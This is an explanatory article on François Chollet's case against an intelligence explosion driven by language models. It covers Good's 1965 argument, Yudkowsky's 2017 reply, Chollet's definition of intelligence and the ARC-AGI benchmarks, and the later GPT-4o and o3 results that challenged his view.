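# François Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion driven by language models, 2023–2025

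## What is an intelligence explosion, and why did Chollet first reject it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI, until its capability far exceeds the human level within a short time. This loop, in which each improvement helps produce the next, is called recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement need not accelerate, and much of the dispute is about whether it would in AI.

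François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who worked for years at Google. He created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and the ARC-AGI tests, which use puzzles to measure how well a machine handles unfamiliar problems. He has argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion since 2017. His first arguments were general, but from 2023 to 2025 he focused on large language models, the neural networks trained on vast amounts of text that power today's chatbots.

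### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

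The steps hold up to the point where a machine designs a better machine, but an explosion requires a further premise about how large each improvement is. Suppose every machine is 1.5 times as capable as the one that designed it. Starting from 1, capability passes 57 after ten rounds. If each gain is instead half the size of the previous one, capability goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and never reaches 2. Every machine in both sequences designs a better one, as Good described. Good also doesn't say how long a round takes, which matters a lot if each new design needs a new factory or a slow experiment. Chollet attacked the missing premise about growth, which the philosopher David Thorstad includes in his restatement of the hypothesis, where the intelligence of artificial agents grows at a rapidly accelerating rate once they can improve themselves.

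### The 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's essay circulated under two titles. Its first critics cited it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", while the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces its opening under the title "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". "Implausibility" fits the arguments better, since nearly all of them appeal to experience. The view Chollet opposed had real support among AI researchers. In a 2015 email survey he cited, 29% of those who responded called an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely, and another 21% thought it a serious possibility.

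Within weeks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading proponent of the explosion hypothesis, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He asked only whether Chollet's reasons against an explosion were sound, and did not try to prove that one would happen.

The essay's most sweeping claim is that general intelligence does not exist, because intelligence is always specific to a situation. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also argued that human and octopus brains are each specialized for their own way of life. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is built to expect hands, a mouth and movable eyes.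 If a mind works only in its own niche, he reasoned, then tuning the brain cannot raise intelligence without limit, just as speeding up a conveyor belt cannot raise the output of a whole factory.

Yudkowsky's answer on the theorem is the best part of his reply. "All possible problems" includes those in worlds without any pattern, where the past is no guide to the future, and our world isn't like that. He used coins as an example. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the next flip has a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ of landing heads. A predictor with the fixed belief that heads come up 73% of the time will do very well on a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule will do nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and also on coins with any other bias. A person does better still, because a person shown heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails will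 spot the cycle, while the estimate from Laplace's rule only moves towards one third. None of the three can beat guessing in a patternless world, but in an orderly one they can be ranked from less general to more general. The theorem doesn't imply that humans are at the top of that ranking.

That answers the argument from the theorem. The octopus example still illustrates the true point that a mind needs suitable experience before it can act well, but Chollet didn't estimate how much. As Yudkowsky remarked, an AI might need three days to learn to use an octopus's body, which would not noticeably slow an intelligence explosion.

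Chollet also held that surroundings set the limit on what a brain can achieve. He argued that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop normal human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had a language of perhaps 5,000 words, no writing, and few hard problems to work on. People with exceptional IQs today do not take over the world. He made the same point in *François Chollet*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that many people now alive are probably as clever as Einstein was as a patent clerk, without anyone noticing.

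Yudkowsky replied that all humans have roughly the same brain, in slightly different sizes, so differences in their achievements show little about what a very different mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no human could walk on the Moon. This is a good objection, and it means that the limited achievements of high-IQ people don't establish a ceiling for machines. His other counterexample is weaker. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players had worked out. But Go can be simulated completely on a computer, so the program could easily generate as much experience as it needed, which a chemist or a chip designer cannot do.

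Chollet also wrote in the essay that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation's language, books, computers and institutions. He argued that no individual could build an AI more intelligent than a human, but that civilisation may do so through the work of countless people over a long time. He expected the resulting AIs to contribute to a collective process too, and to be unable to design a more intelligent AI alone. Yudkowsky replied that single systems sometimes surpass humanity's accumulated effort, as the computer Deep Blue did in chess. He also cited a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, and took it as a sign that human brains combine rather badly.

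Yudkowsky's most useful contribution here is a thought experiment about AI researchers whose minds run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. This is only a guess, but it narrows the disagreement because it assumes that bottlenecks remove 95% of the gain, and the researchers would still do half a century of research in a year.

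### Science as a self-improving system

The essay's argument about feedback loops has lasted best. Chollet argued that recursive self-improvement is common. Robots help to manufacture better robots, empires use their armies to gain the means for larger armies, and money makes money. These systems do not explode, he argued, because when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His main example was science, which he saw as the closest existing thing to a superhuman AI that improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

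He developed the point on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Counts of papers and patents rise exponentially, but he argued that they measure science's inputs, because they track the number of people working in it. For output, he cited a study by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen in which, as Chollet described it, panels of experts rated the significance of major discoveries from roughly the last century. The ratings stayed flat over time in every discipline, so exponentially growing resources had produced linear progress. This happens, he argued, because early researchers in a field make the easy discoveries, and their successors have more to learn, more colleagues to keep up with and more expensive experiments to run. He called this "exponential friction".

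Yudkowsky objected to Chollet's general rule. He argued that world economic output has grown exponentially for a long time, even though every input could have become a bottleneck, because people keep finding ways round shortages. He broadly agreed with Chollet's example, science in recent decades, and blamed bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak sympathised with other parts of Chollet's essay but disagreed with the part about science. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he wrote that scientific progress has been accelerating precisely because science builds on its own results.

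Even if Chollet is right about the record, it settles less than he wanted. A small model makes the gap visible. Let $S$ be accumulated progress and $R$ the research effort, and suppose that problems get exponentially harder as progress accumulates, so that

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R\,e^{-kS},$$

where $k$ is the rate at which they get harder. If effort grows exponentially for outside reasons, such as rising population and budgets, then $S$ settles into a straight line. That is Chollet's picture of science. In Good's scenario, however, the effort comes from the machines and grows with their own progress, say as $R = e^{mS}$. Progress then runs at $e^{(m-k)S}$. It explodes if $m$ is larger than $k$, and slows to a crawl if $m$ is smaller. The history of science offers some evidence about $k$. It offers very little about $m$, because until recently every additional researcher had to be born and educated.

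In the same interview, Chollet said he suspected that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because the scientific community expects linear progress. If so, the linear trend is partly a result of how people set budgets, which further weakens the analogy. He described his argument as an intuition meant to question a dominant story, not as an attempt to prove anything.

### A definition of intelligence, and a test

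Neither side in 2017 had a precise account of the thing that was supposed to explode. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed one. He separated skill, meaning how well a system does a given task, from intelligence, meaning how efficiently it turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

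to a system's intelligence, and one averages over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks one values. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the distance between the simplest behaviour that would have worked in practice sessions and the behaviour needed in the real test. Chollet defined all three through the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do the job. No general procedure can compute such lengths, so the formula is a guide for designing tests and cannot itself hand out scores.

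Suppose two programs learn the same game and end up equally good at it, but one needs 10 practice rounds and the other 100. If both have a skill of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.2, and experience counts as 0.3 for the quick learner and 0.8 for the slow one, then the quick learner scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1, and the slow one scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5, even though they play equally well.

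This is why Chollet thought that wins at games proved little. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill. His example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players well below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

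The paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of puzzles on coloured grids. In one puzzle, each example shows a grid with a diagonal line and a red obstacle, next to a second grid in which the line has continued, hit the obstacle and bounced off. The test-taker sees a few such pairs, without being told the rule, and then has to draw the finished version of a new starting grid.

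Each puzzle has 3.3 example pairs on average, and the grids use ten colours and measure up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker must choose the size of the answer grid as well as its contents, gets three attempts, and earns credit only if every cell is right. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only the basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that psychologists believe humans are born with or acquire very early. Chollet tried to hold priors and experience roughly constant so that differences in score would reflect intelligence.

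Chollet himself listed it as a weakness of ARC that nobody had shown its scores to predict success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same concern, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

Chollet's essay denied that general intelligence exists, but two years later his paper proposed a benchmark for it. He reconciled the two by treating generality as relative. He compared it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human intelligence is general only across the range of tasks that make up human life, and the formula always refers to some such range. He still rejected universal intelligence, a single scale for all minds and all problems.

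This is consistent, but it means giving up part of the essay's argument. Chollet now acknowledged that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over problems in a way that doesn't match the actual universe, as Yudkowsky had objected. He also wrote that there is no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and that machines might one day generalise better than people or across a wider range of tasks. If so, the situational nature of intelligence no longer rules out an explosion. The claims about bottlenecks still stand, because a formula for how well a system learns from experience can't be used to predict how fast the world will supply that experience. The definition also gave Chollet a new argument, because it allows a machine to have enormous skill and very little intelligence, which is how he was describing language models by 2024.

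## Why did Chollet think language models could not start an explosion?

Chollet made his best-known case against language models in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 11 June 2024. The interview was about a new prize. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, were offering over $1 million, mostly for programs that could solve ARC-AGI-1. Neither Chollet nor Patel mentioned an intelligence explosion or self-improving AI. They argued about whether language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Chollet meant a system that can quickly master any new task from very little data. The interview bears on an explosion only indirectly. Research requires dealing with novelty, so a system that can't do that can't take over AI research.

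Chollet drew part of this connection himself in the same month, on the physicist Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast. Carroll asked him about the dream of letting AI program a smarter AI, which would then program a still smarter one. Chollet replied that senior software engineers are very good at solving new problems but still can't invent AGI. He said a language model had no chance of inventing it, since it couldn't even solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

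The whole argument runs as follows. Chollet did not say the parts labelled "implied" in either interview, and they are a reconstruction.

1. To start an intelligence explosion, language models would have to do most of the research that produces better AI. (Implied.)
2. That research requires solutions to new problems. (Stated for the invention of AGI, implied for smaller improvements.)
3. A language model can retrieve and blend solutions it has stored, but it can't build a solution to an unfamiliar problem. (Stated.)
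4. Larger models and more training data don't remove this limit. (Stated.)
5. So language models can't take over AI research, and can't start an explosion. (Stated for the invention of AGI, implied for the explosion.)

Premise 2 is open to doubt. In Good's scenario a machine only has to design a somewhat better machine, and a lot of AI research is routine work such as cleaning data and tuning code. A model that did only the routine work might still help produce a better successor. Chollet has to answer this with premise 4, which implies that the successor would have more skill but be no better at new problems, so people would still have to supply every new idea.

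Patel said he was playing devil's advocate. Many of his objections came from friends in the field who expected AGI within a couple of years, and he admitted he had found their explanations for the models' poor ARC-AGI-1 scores somewhat contrived.

### A memory that can blend what it stores

Chollet told Patel that a language model is an "interpolative memory", an idea he had worked out the previous autumn. In a post on X on 3 October 2023, partly reproduced in The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*, he described a language model as a repository of millions of "vector programs" mined from human writing. He explained what he meant six days later in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*.

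He began with word2vec, a Google system from 2013 that represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words that often occur together end up close together. Directions in the space also turned out to have meanings, so that one can do arithmetic with words:

$$V(\text{king}) - V(\text{man}) + V(\text{woman}) \approx V(\text{queen}).$$

A language model builds a far richer space of this kind. In each layer, it replaces the point for every word with a weighted mixture of the points for the words around it, giving more weight to those already close to it. With dozens of layers, it learns transformations much more complicated than the step from "king" to "queen", such as rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare. These transformations are the vector programs, and a prompt works like a search query for them. The words "rewrite this in the style of" pick out a program, and "Shakespeare"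 and the poem are its inputs.

Because the space is continuous, a model can also blend the programs it has stored. Chollet told Carroll that a model can average "talk like a pirate" and "talk like Shakespeare" to produce a Shakespearean pirate. So a model working from what he called "memory" can write sentences that nobody has written before, but he thought it couldn't get far from what its training examples cover. He suspected that models seem creative because nobody has read everything in their training data.

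His evidence in the essay was that models are sensitive to wording. "Rewrite" and "rephrase" describe the same task, so a model that understood the request would respond the same way to either. This evidence is suggestive at best, since wording affects people's answers too. Chollet offered the database picture as one of several useful ways to think about language models.

### Retrieving a program or writing a new one

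Much of Chollet's argument with Patel was about what "reasoning" means. Chollet said it could mean finding the right template in memory and filling in new values, or putting together a new program from parts of old ones when no template fits. He accepted that language models did the first, but thought the second was far harder and that they could hardly do it.

Patel thought it took some reasoning to solve a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the best models scored about 95%. In his example, one fifth of a class of 30 are 12 years old, one third are 13 and one tenth are 11, and the task is to find how many are some other age (30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11). Chollet called GSM8K a memorisation benchmark. Patel replied that leading models did just as well on a new set of similar questions written by the company Scale AI. This result rules out memorised answers, but it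 doesn't rebut Chollet's claim that the models had memorised templates, because new questions of the same type fit the same templates.

His own example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, A becomes D. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed with a shift of nine. The procedure is the same for every number, so a model that had learned it would handle any shift. JWS (2024) wrote in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary on the interview, that this claim was true, although even a fellow sceptic had doubted it.

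Chollet gave Carroll a similar case. Early versions of GPT-4, asked whether one kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers was heavier, would answer that they weighed the same, repeating the answer to the classic riddle, which compares one kilogram of each. OpenAI had since fixed this, but Chollet said developers could make such repairs only one pattern at a time, and that every large AI company employed thousands of people to write and correct answers. These failures are good evidence that the models of the time often retrieved an answer when they should have worked one out, but they don't establish that the models always did so, which premise 3 requires.

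Patel's best counterexample was Google's Gemini 1.5. Google had given it a dictionary and a grammar book for a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in its training data, and according to Patel it could then translate into that language. He added that he couldn't do the same with a Spanish dictionary. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its training data. He said that if Patel were right about its ability to learn, language models would also do well on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles are much simpler.

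This is his weakest answer in the interview. He didn't say what the template was, and one could explain away any success by appealing to an unspecified template. The failure on ARC-AGI-1 shows that the models struggled with one kind of novelty, but it doesn't show that translating an unseen language involved no novelty. JWS, who sided with Chollet on most points, wasn't sure who did better in this exchange.

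Patel also objected that people need repeated practice. Children spend years practising algebra, yet nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorised" algebra, so Patel questioned using the word for a model with the same skill. Chollet partly agreed. He said that most of what people learn in school is memorisation, that someone who learns to add is memorising a program, and that reasoning needs memory to supply its building blocks. He said people always combine memory and reasoning, even when they prove theorems, but aren't limited to memory. This position is consistent, but it makes the dispute about how much a system can do beyond its memory, which only tests on unfamiliar tasks can settle.

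### More skill, the same intelligence

The case for building larger models rested on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. Chollet objected to the way people measured performance. If a benchmark rewards stored knowledge, a model that stores more will score higher, even if it is no better at handling new problems. He told Patel that GPT-4 had more skill than earlier models, over a wider range of tasks, but "the same degree of generalization".

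In conversation with Carroll, Chollet compared a language model to GitHub, a website that holds an enormous collection of computer programs. He argued that a first-year computer science student knows very few programs but is better than GitHub at writing one for a new problem, and that making GitHub a thousand times larger would not make it a programmer.

Patel thought that larger models were visibly generalising better. GPT-4 could do school mathematics, which GPT-2 couldn't. Larger models also learn more from each example. He suggested that the models might simply be too small, because he said they had fewer than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with the 10 to 30 trillion connections in a human brain. He also brought up "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, finds a rule that works on new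 ones.

Chollet conceded that larger models learn more efficiently because they have more building blocks to reuse. He also accepted that a model has limited room, so it has to compress what it learns into short, reusable programs, which generalise better than longer ones. He agreed that this gives language models "some degree of generalization", and when Patel described them as covering the earliest part of a spectrum that leads to human intelligence, Chollet said, "I think so."

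After these concessions, premise 4 depends on his claim that the generalisation will always remain local. He argued that a language model is "a big parametric curve", a smooth mathematical function that developers fit to data, and that such a curve works only near that data. But he didn't show that a large enough curve can't contain a general method for solving problems. When Patel suggested that the middle layers of a model might be assembling new programs, Chollet answered, "Possibly. Why not?" He then said that if so, the model should solve ARC-AGI-1, since the programs that solve its puzzles are extremely simple.

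So Chollet's argument about the nature of language models depended on a test result. By his account, bright adults would score 90–95% on ARC-AGI-1, the workers his team had recruited online scored about 85%, and a five-year-old would get more than half the puzzles right. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020. Patel asked whether models struggled only because they received the coloured grids as strings of digits. Chollet replied that models did fine on small variations of puzzles they had trained on, so they could evidently read the grids.

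The gap between people and models was real, but a low score shows only what existing models lack, and Patel expected the next ones to improve as they had on other benchmarks. Two of his friends had spent a night trying to solve the puzzles with Claude 3 Opus. They gave it worked explanations, had it write short programs, and reported a score of 25% on the public puzzles. Those puzzles were on GitHub, so the model might have seen them in training.

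Chollet gave Carroll a second reason to doubt scaling. Developers had already used nearly all the available text, and he didn't think they could find even twice as much new text. He argued that more computing power would be of little use without more data, because training a model means fitting a curve to data. He thought companies could still improve their models by selecting better data.

### A world that keeps changing

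Patel asked why this should matter if developers can train a model on nearly everything, which would make nearly every task familiar to it. Chollet answered that the number of possible tasks is infinite and that the world changes every day. Many insects get by on behaviour fixed in their genes because their surroundings are predictable enough. He argued that humans evolved general intelligence because their surroundings were not predictable enough for that. He compared life to a strategy game in which fog hides part of the map and the rest may have changed since the player last looked. A player could memorise every route if the map were complete and never changed.

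Patel also asked when an employer would notice that a programmer was really a language model. "Probably on the first day", Chollet said, because software development involves new problems all the time.

Even so, Chollet made an important concession, that memorisation could be enough to automate a great deal of work. Patel described a future in which AI had learned the skills of every remote worker from recordings of their screens, replaced them all, and was producing trillions of dollars of output. Asked whether that could still be memorisation, Chollet said "Sure". He said memorisation can automate almost anything as long as the work doesn't change, and he accepted that many jobs might be like that. He had taken the same view in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *Simon Willison's Weblog* on 10 February 2024: "Memorization works, as long as you don't need to adapt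 to novelty."

Language models could therefore transform the economy without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. Whether they could also speed up AI research depends on how much of it is routine, which he never estimated. If people had to supply only a few new ideas a year and machines did the rest, progress might become much faster even if premise 3 were true. But this would not be Good's loop, in which machines also supply the ideas.

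### The missing part

Chollet thought that machines could be capable of invention but that language models lacked one component, and he thought he knew roughly what it was. In program synthesis, a computer combines simple operations into candidate programs until one of them fits the examples. One or two examples may be enough, but the number of candidates grows exponentially as programs get longer. ARC-AGI-1 entrants using this method typically worked with 100 to 200 basic operations. With 150 operations, there are $150^6$, or about 11 trillion, possible sequences of six steps.

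By contrast, deep learning, the training of large neural networks, finds solutions quickly but needs huge amounts of data. Chollet wanted to use it to guide the search. One network would suggest promising next steps, and another would judge whether a half-finished program was worth continuing. If the suggestions cut the options at each step from 150 to five, only $5^6$, or 15,625, six-step sequences would remain. He compared this to chess, where a player intuitively picks out a few good moves and then works through them.

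The best entry on ARC-AGI-1 at the time already did somewhat more than an ordinary language model. Jack Cole had scored about 35% with a model of only 240 million parameters. A language model normally doesn't change while people use it, but Cole retrained his on the examples in each new puzzle before it answered. Chollet said the score would fall to 1 or 2% without this step. He found the result fascinating and called it a form of program synthesis. But he objected that Cole had first trained the model on millions of artificial puzzles, while a child needs none.

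Patel's friends agreed that scaling alone wouldn't produce AGI. They thought that large models already had the hard part, a rich store of concepts, and that developers could add deliberate reasoning fairly easily, for instance by rewarding models for chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet thought that the store of concepts was the easy part and that the reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". When Patel pressed him, Chollet said it was an empirical question.

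This disagreement is more important than the one about memory because it concerns systems that companies might build. Chollet told Carroll that a language model could not make discoveries by itself, but that a hybrid of a language model and a search system might be able to invent things. Premise 3 therefore doesn't apply to such hybrids, and would do little to rule out an explosion if they were easy to build.

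Chollet gave Carroll a separate reason for doubting that automated search would invent AGI. Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter candidate designs and keep the best, can find things that no human would think of, and one had produced a very novel antenna. But he said that testing ideas is the expensive part of AI research. People are already good at having ideas, so getting a machine to generate them saves little. Researchers had used enormous computing power to search automatically for better neural network designs, and he said that none of the popular designs had come from those searches. "AI is not idea constrained today", he said. About a minute later he told Carroll that the field was stuck and needed new ideas, which was why he was offering a prize. He may have meant that people could easily have the ideas if they weren't all working on language models, but the two remarks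 are hard to reconcile.

### What would have changed his mind

Chollet told Patel he would reconsider if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data. Patel asked whether a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-1 would mean that language models were on track for AGI. Chollet said "Quite possibly, yes", provided nobody had trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test. He warned that "you can always cheat" by training on hundreds of millions of artificial puzzles. He also said a solution without cheating would probably not be AGI, but would be a huge milestone on the way there.

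He made several predictions around the same time, some of them quite specific.

| Date and source | Chollet's prediction |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2024, recorded by Willison | Using language models to write 100 times as many low-quality papers will slow science down. |
| 11 June 2024, to Patel | A language model will probably not reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, though it might. |
| 11 June 2024, to Patel | In five years there will be more software engineers than today. |
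| June 2024, to Carroll | GPT-5 will probably come out at the end of the year, and will be a big disappointment because it won't be meaningfully better than GPT-4. |
| June 2024, to Carroll | Language models will not have much impact on science. |

He also told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed the company for ending the open publication of leading research and for starting a wave of excitement about language models that drew people and money away from everything else. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. The figure is hard to take literally, because he told Carroll that nobody could predict when AGI would arrive. He said its arrival depended on an invention that no one had made yet, but that someone might make the following year.

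## Did later results refute his view of language models?

The first serious challenge to Chollet's position appeared within days of his interview with Patel. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had begun working on ARC-AGI-1 shortly before the interview because a colleague was sure he could beat the record with a language model. Greenblatt (2024) reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved half of a random sample of 100 puzzles from the public test set.

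### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

Greenblatt asked GPT-4o to reason about the rule behind the examples and then write it as a Python program, rather than draw the finished grid itself. For each puzzle he collected about 5,000 programs and ran them on the examples. He then showed GPT-4o what each of the 12 closest programs had produced and collected about 3,000 attempted corrections. The rules allowed three answers per puzzle, so he submitted the three most common answers from the programs that had reproduced every example. The project took him six days and cost about $40,000 in OpenAI fees.

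Without the corrections, the score would have been 37%. The corrections fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures, which raised it to about 50%. Each doubling of the number of programs added only about three percentage points. Greenblatt calculated that he would need around two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%, his guess at what ordinary online workers would score on these puzzles. They had scored 85% on easier ones. Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o often misread the colours in larger grids, and its programs were often off by one cell.

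Greenblatt at first claimed a record, because the best earlier score was 34%. But that score came from a private set of puzzles, and he corrected the post after commenters pointed out that the same system had done about as well as his on the public ones. The public puzzles could also have been in GPT-4o's training data. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet and Knoop's contest, then opened a leaderboard based on a new "semi-private" set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives Greenblatt's score as 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle, and GPT-4o's as 5% when it answered directly, so memorised answers explain little of his result.

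Greenblatt argued that three claims could not all be true: a score of about 50% requires at least a little learning on each puzzle, picking from a few thousand programs is not itself learning, and language models never learn while in use. He rejected the third. The first is disputable, because ARC Prize said that brute-force search without any AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1. But brute force needs vastly more than a few thousand attempts. The 150 basic operations in the earlier example can form about 11 trillion six-step programs, and 8,000 random draws would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of including any particular one. GPT-4o must have been using the examples to guide its guesses.

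JWS, who had defended Chollet after the interview, replied that a model whose weights stay fixed isn't learning anything. Greenblatt answered that the model's internal activations change as it reads, and that a person's memory of the last minute also depends on a temporary brain state. JWS agreed that the three claims were a good challenge and found none of the possible resolutions satisfying.

JWS and Greenblatt also disagreed about who had solved the puzzles. JWS praised the work but thought the intelligence came from Greenblatt, who had written the long prompts with worked reasoning, redrawn the grids as text and designed the search. JWS saw the result as a system containing a language model, like CICERO, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. Greenblatt replied that by this standard humans never went to the Moon, since it took humans plus culture, organisations and science. He expected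 the score to collapse if GPT-3 replaced GPT-4o, because GPT-3 could hardly write code.

JWS had a better objection, that such a system is hard to scale up. Developers know how to make a language model larger, but scaffolding built for one kind of puzzle may be useless or even harmful on other tasks. In 2024 that was a fair reason not to draw strong conclusions from the score.

According to a commenter under Greenblatt's post, Chollet answered that a language model combined with a code interpreter is "neurosymbolic", and that generating programs and checking them is program synthesis. This was consistent with the hybrid he had recommended to Patel, so he could count the result as support. Greenblatt objected that if any use of Python qualifies, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods means very little. Chollet had also told Patel that adding reasoning to a store of concepts was the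 very hard part, yet one person had built a crude version in six days.

### OpenAI's o3

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and that o1 was still a curve fitted to data.

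o3, a successor to o1, followed three months later. Chollet had early access to the results and wrote ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of computing power, one about 172 times the other.

| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
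| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are later estimates, based on the price of a related model. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. A few hundred published puzzles are far fewer than the hundreds of millions Chollet had warned Patel about, although OpenAI gave no further details. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

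Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He repeated that earlier language models could not recombine their stored programs into a new one while working on a problem, but wrote that the "o series of models fixes that". He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which were promising.

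He had two reservations about this method. First, such programs are written in words, so a computer can't simply run them to see whether they work, and the judge may go wrong on problems far from its training. Second, he believed that o3 depended on reasoning examples labelled by human experts, whereas a program like AlphaZero can teach itself a board game. In a statement of 6 January 2025 that Willison recorded, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but gave little indication of how close a system was to human intelligence.

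### Did he move the goalposts?

Critics had complained since the summer of 2024 that Chollet counted a low score on ARC-AGI-1 against language models but would count a high score for them only if he approved of the method. After o3, critics accused him of keeping his theory by changing what it was about.

The charge is unfair on one point, because Chollet didn't invent these qualifications after the fact. He had told Patel in advance that even an honest solution would probably not be AGI, and ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022.

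He did shift on another point. In June he had said that language models would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI if they reached 80%. In December he credited o3's score to a new architecture, and wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced it. His explanation rests on a guess about how o3 works, which OpenAI had not published. Willison also doubted whether o3 was still a language model. Greenblatt, however, had defined the term in June to cover any AI that relies heavily on pretraining and continues the existing line of development, and o3 fits that definition.

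By the same definition, Chollet's forecast that a language model would probably not reach 80% within a year was wrong, since one did so in six months. The forecast was not absurd, because he had allowed that it might happen, and o3 fell just short at the lower level of computing power. Greenblatt had given a 35% chance that three top engineers with $10 million of computing power could get GPT-4o to 85% within a year, for under $100 per puzzle. He later judged his predictions reasonable but a little too cautious about AI progress.

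Chollet had said that language models lacked one component, and within months a company added something he accepted as a version of it. For an intelligence explosion, that speed matters more than whether the resulting system is still called a language model.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but was harder for AI, while people could still solve it without training. Chollet had expected o3 to score under 30% even with a lot of computing power, and a smart person to score over 95%. The 2025 contest allowed entrants little computing power, and its winner scored 24%. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles, for less than $8 per puzzle, by building extra software around OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

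A year later the contest was over. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. All the winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection, so they didn't use the largest commercial models to get these scores.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the old format with a series of small games. The test-taker is not told the rules or the goal. At each step it sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and it must work out by trial and error what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. This test is much closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the earlier versions were, because each action is a unit of experience.

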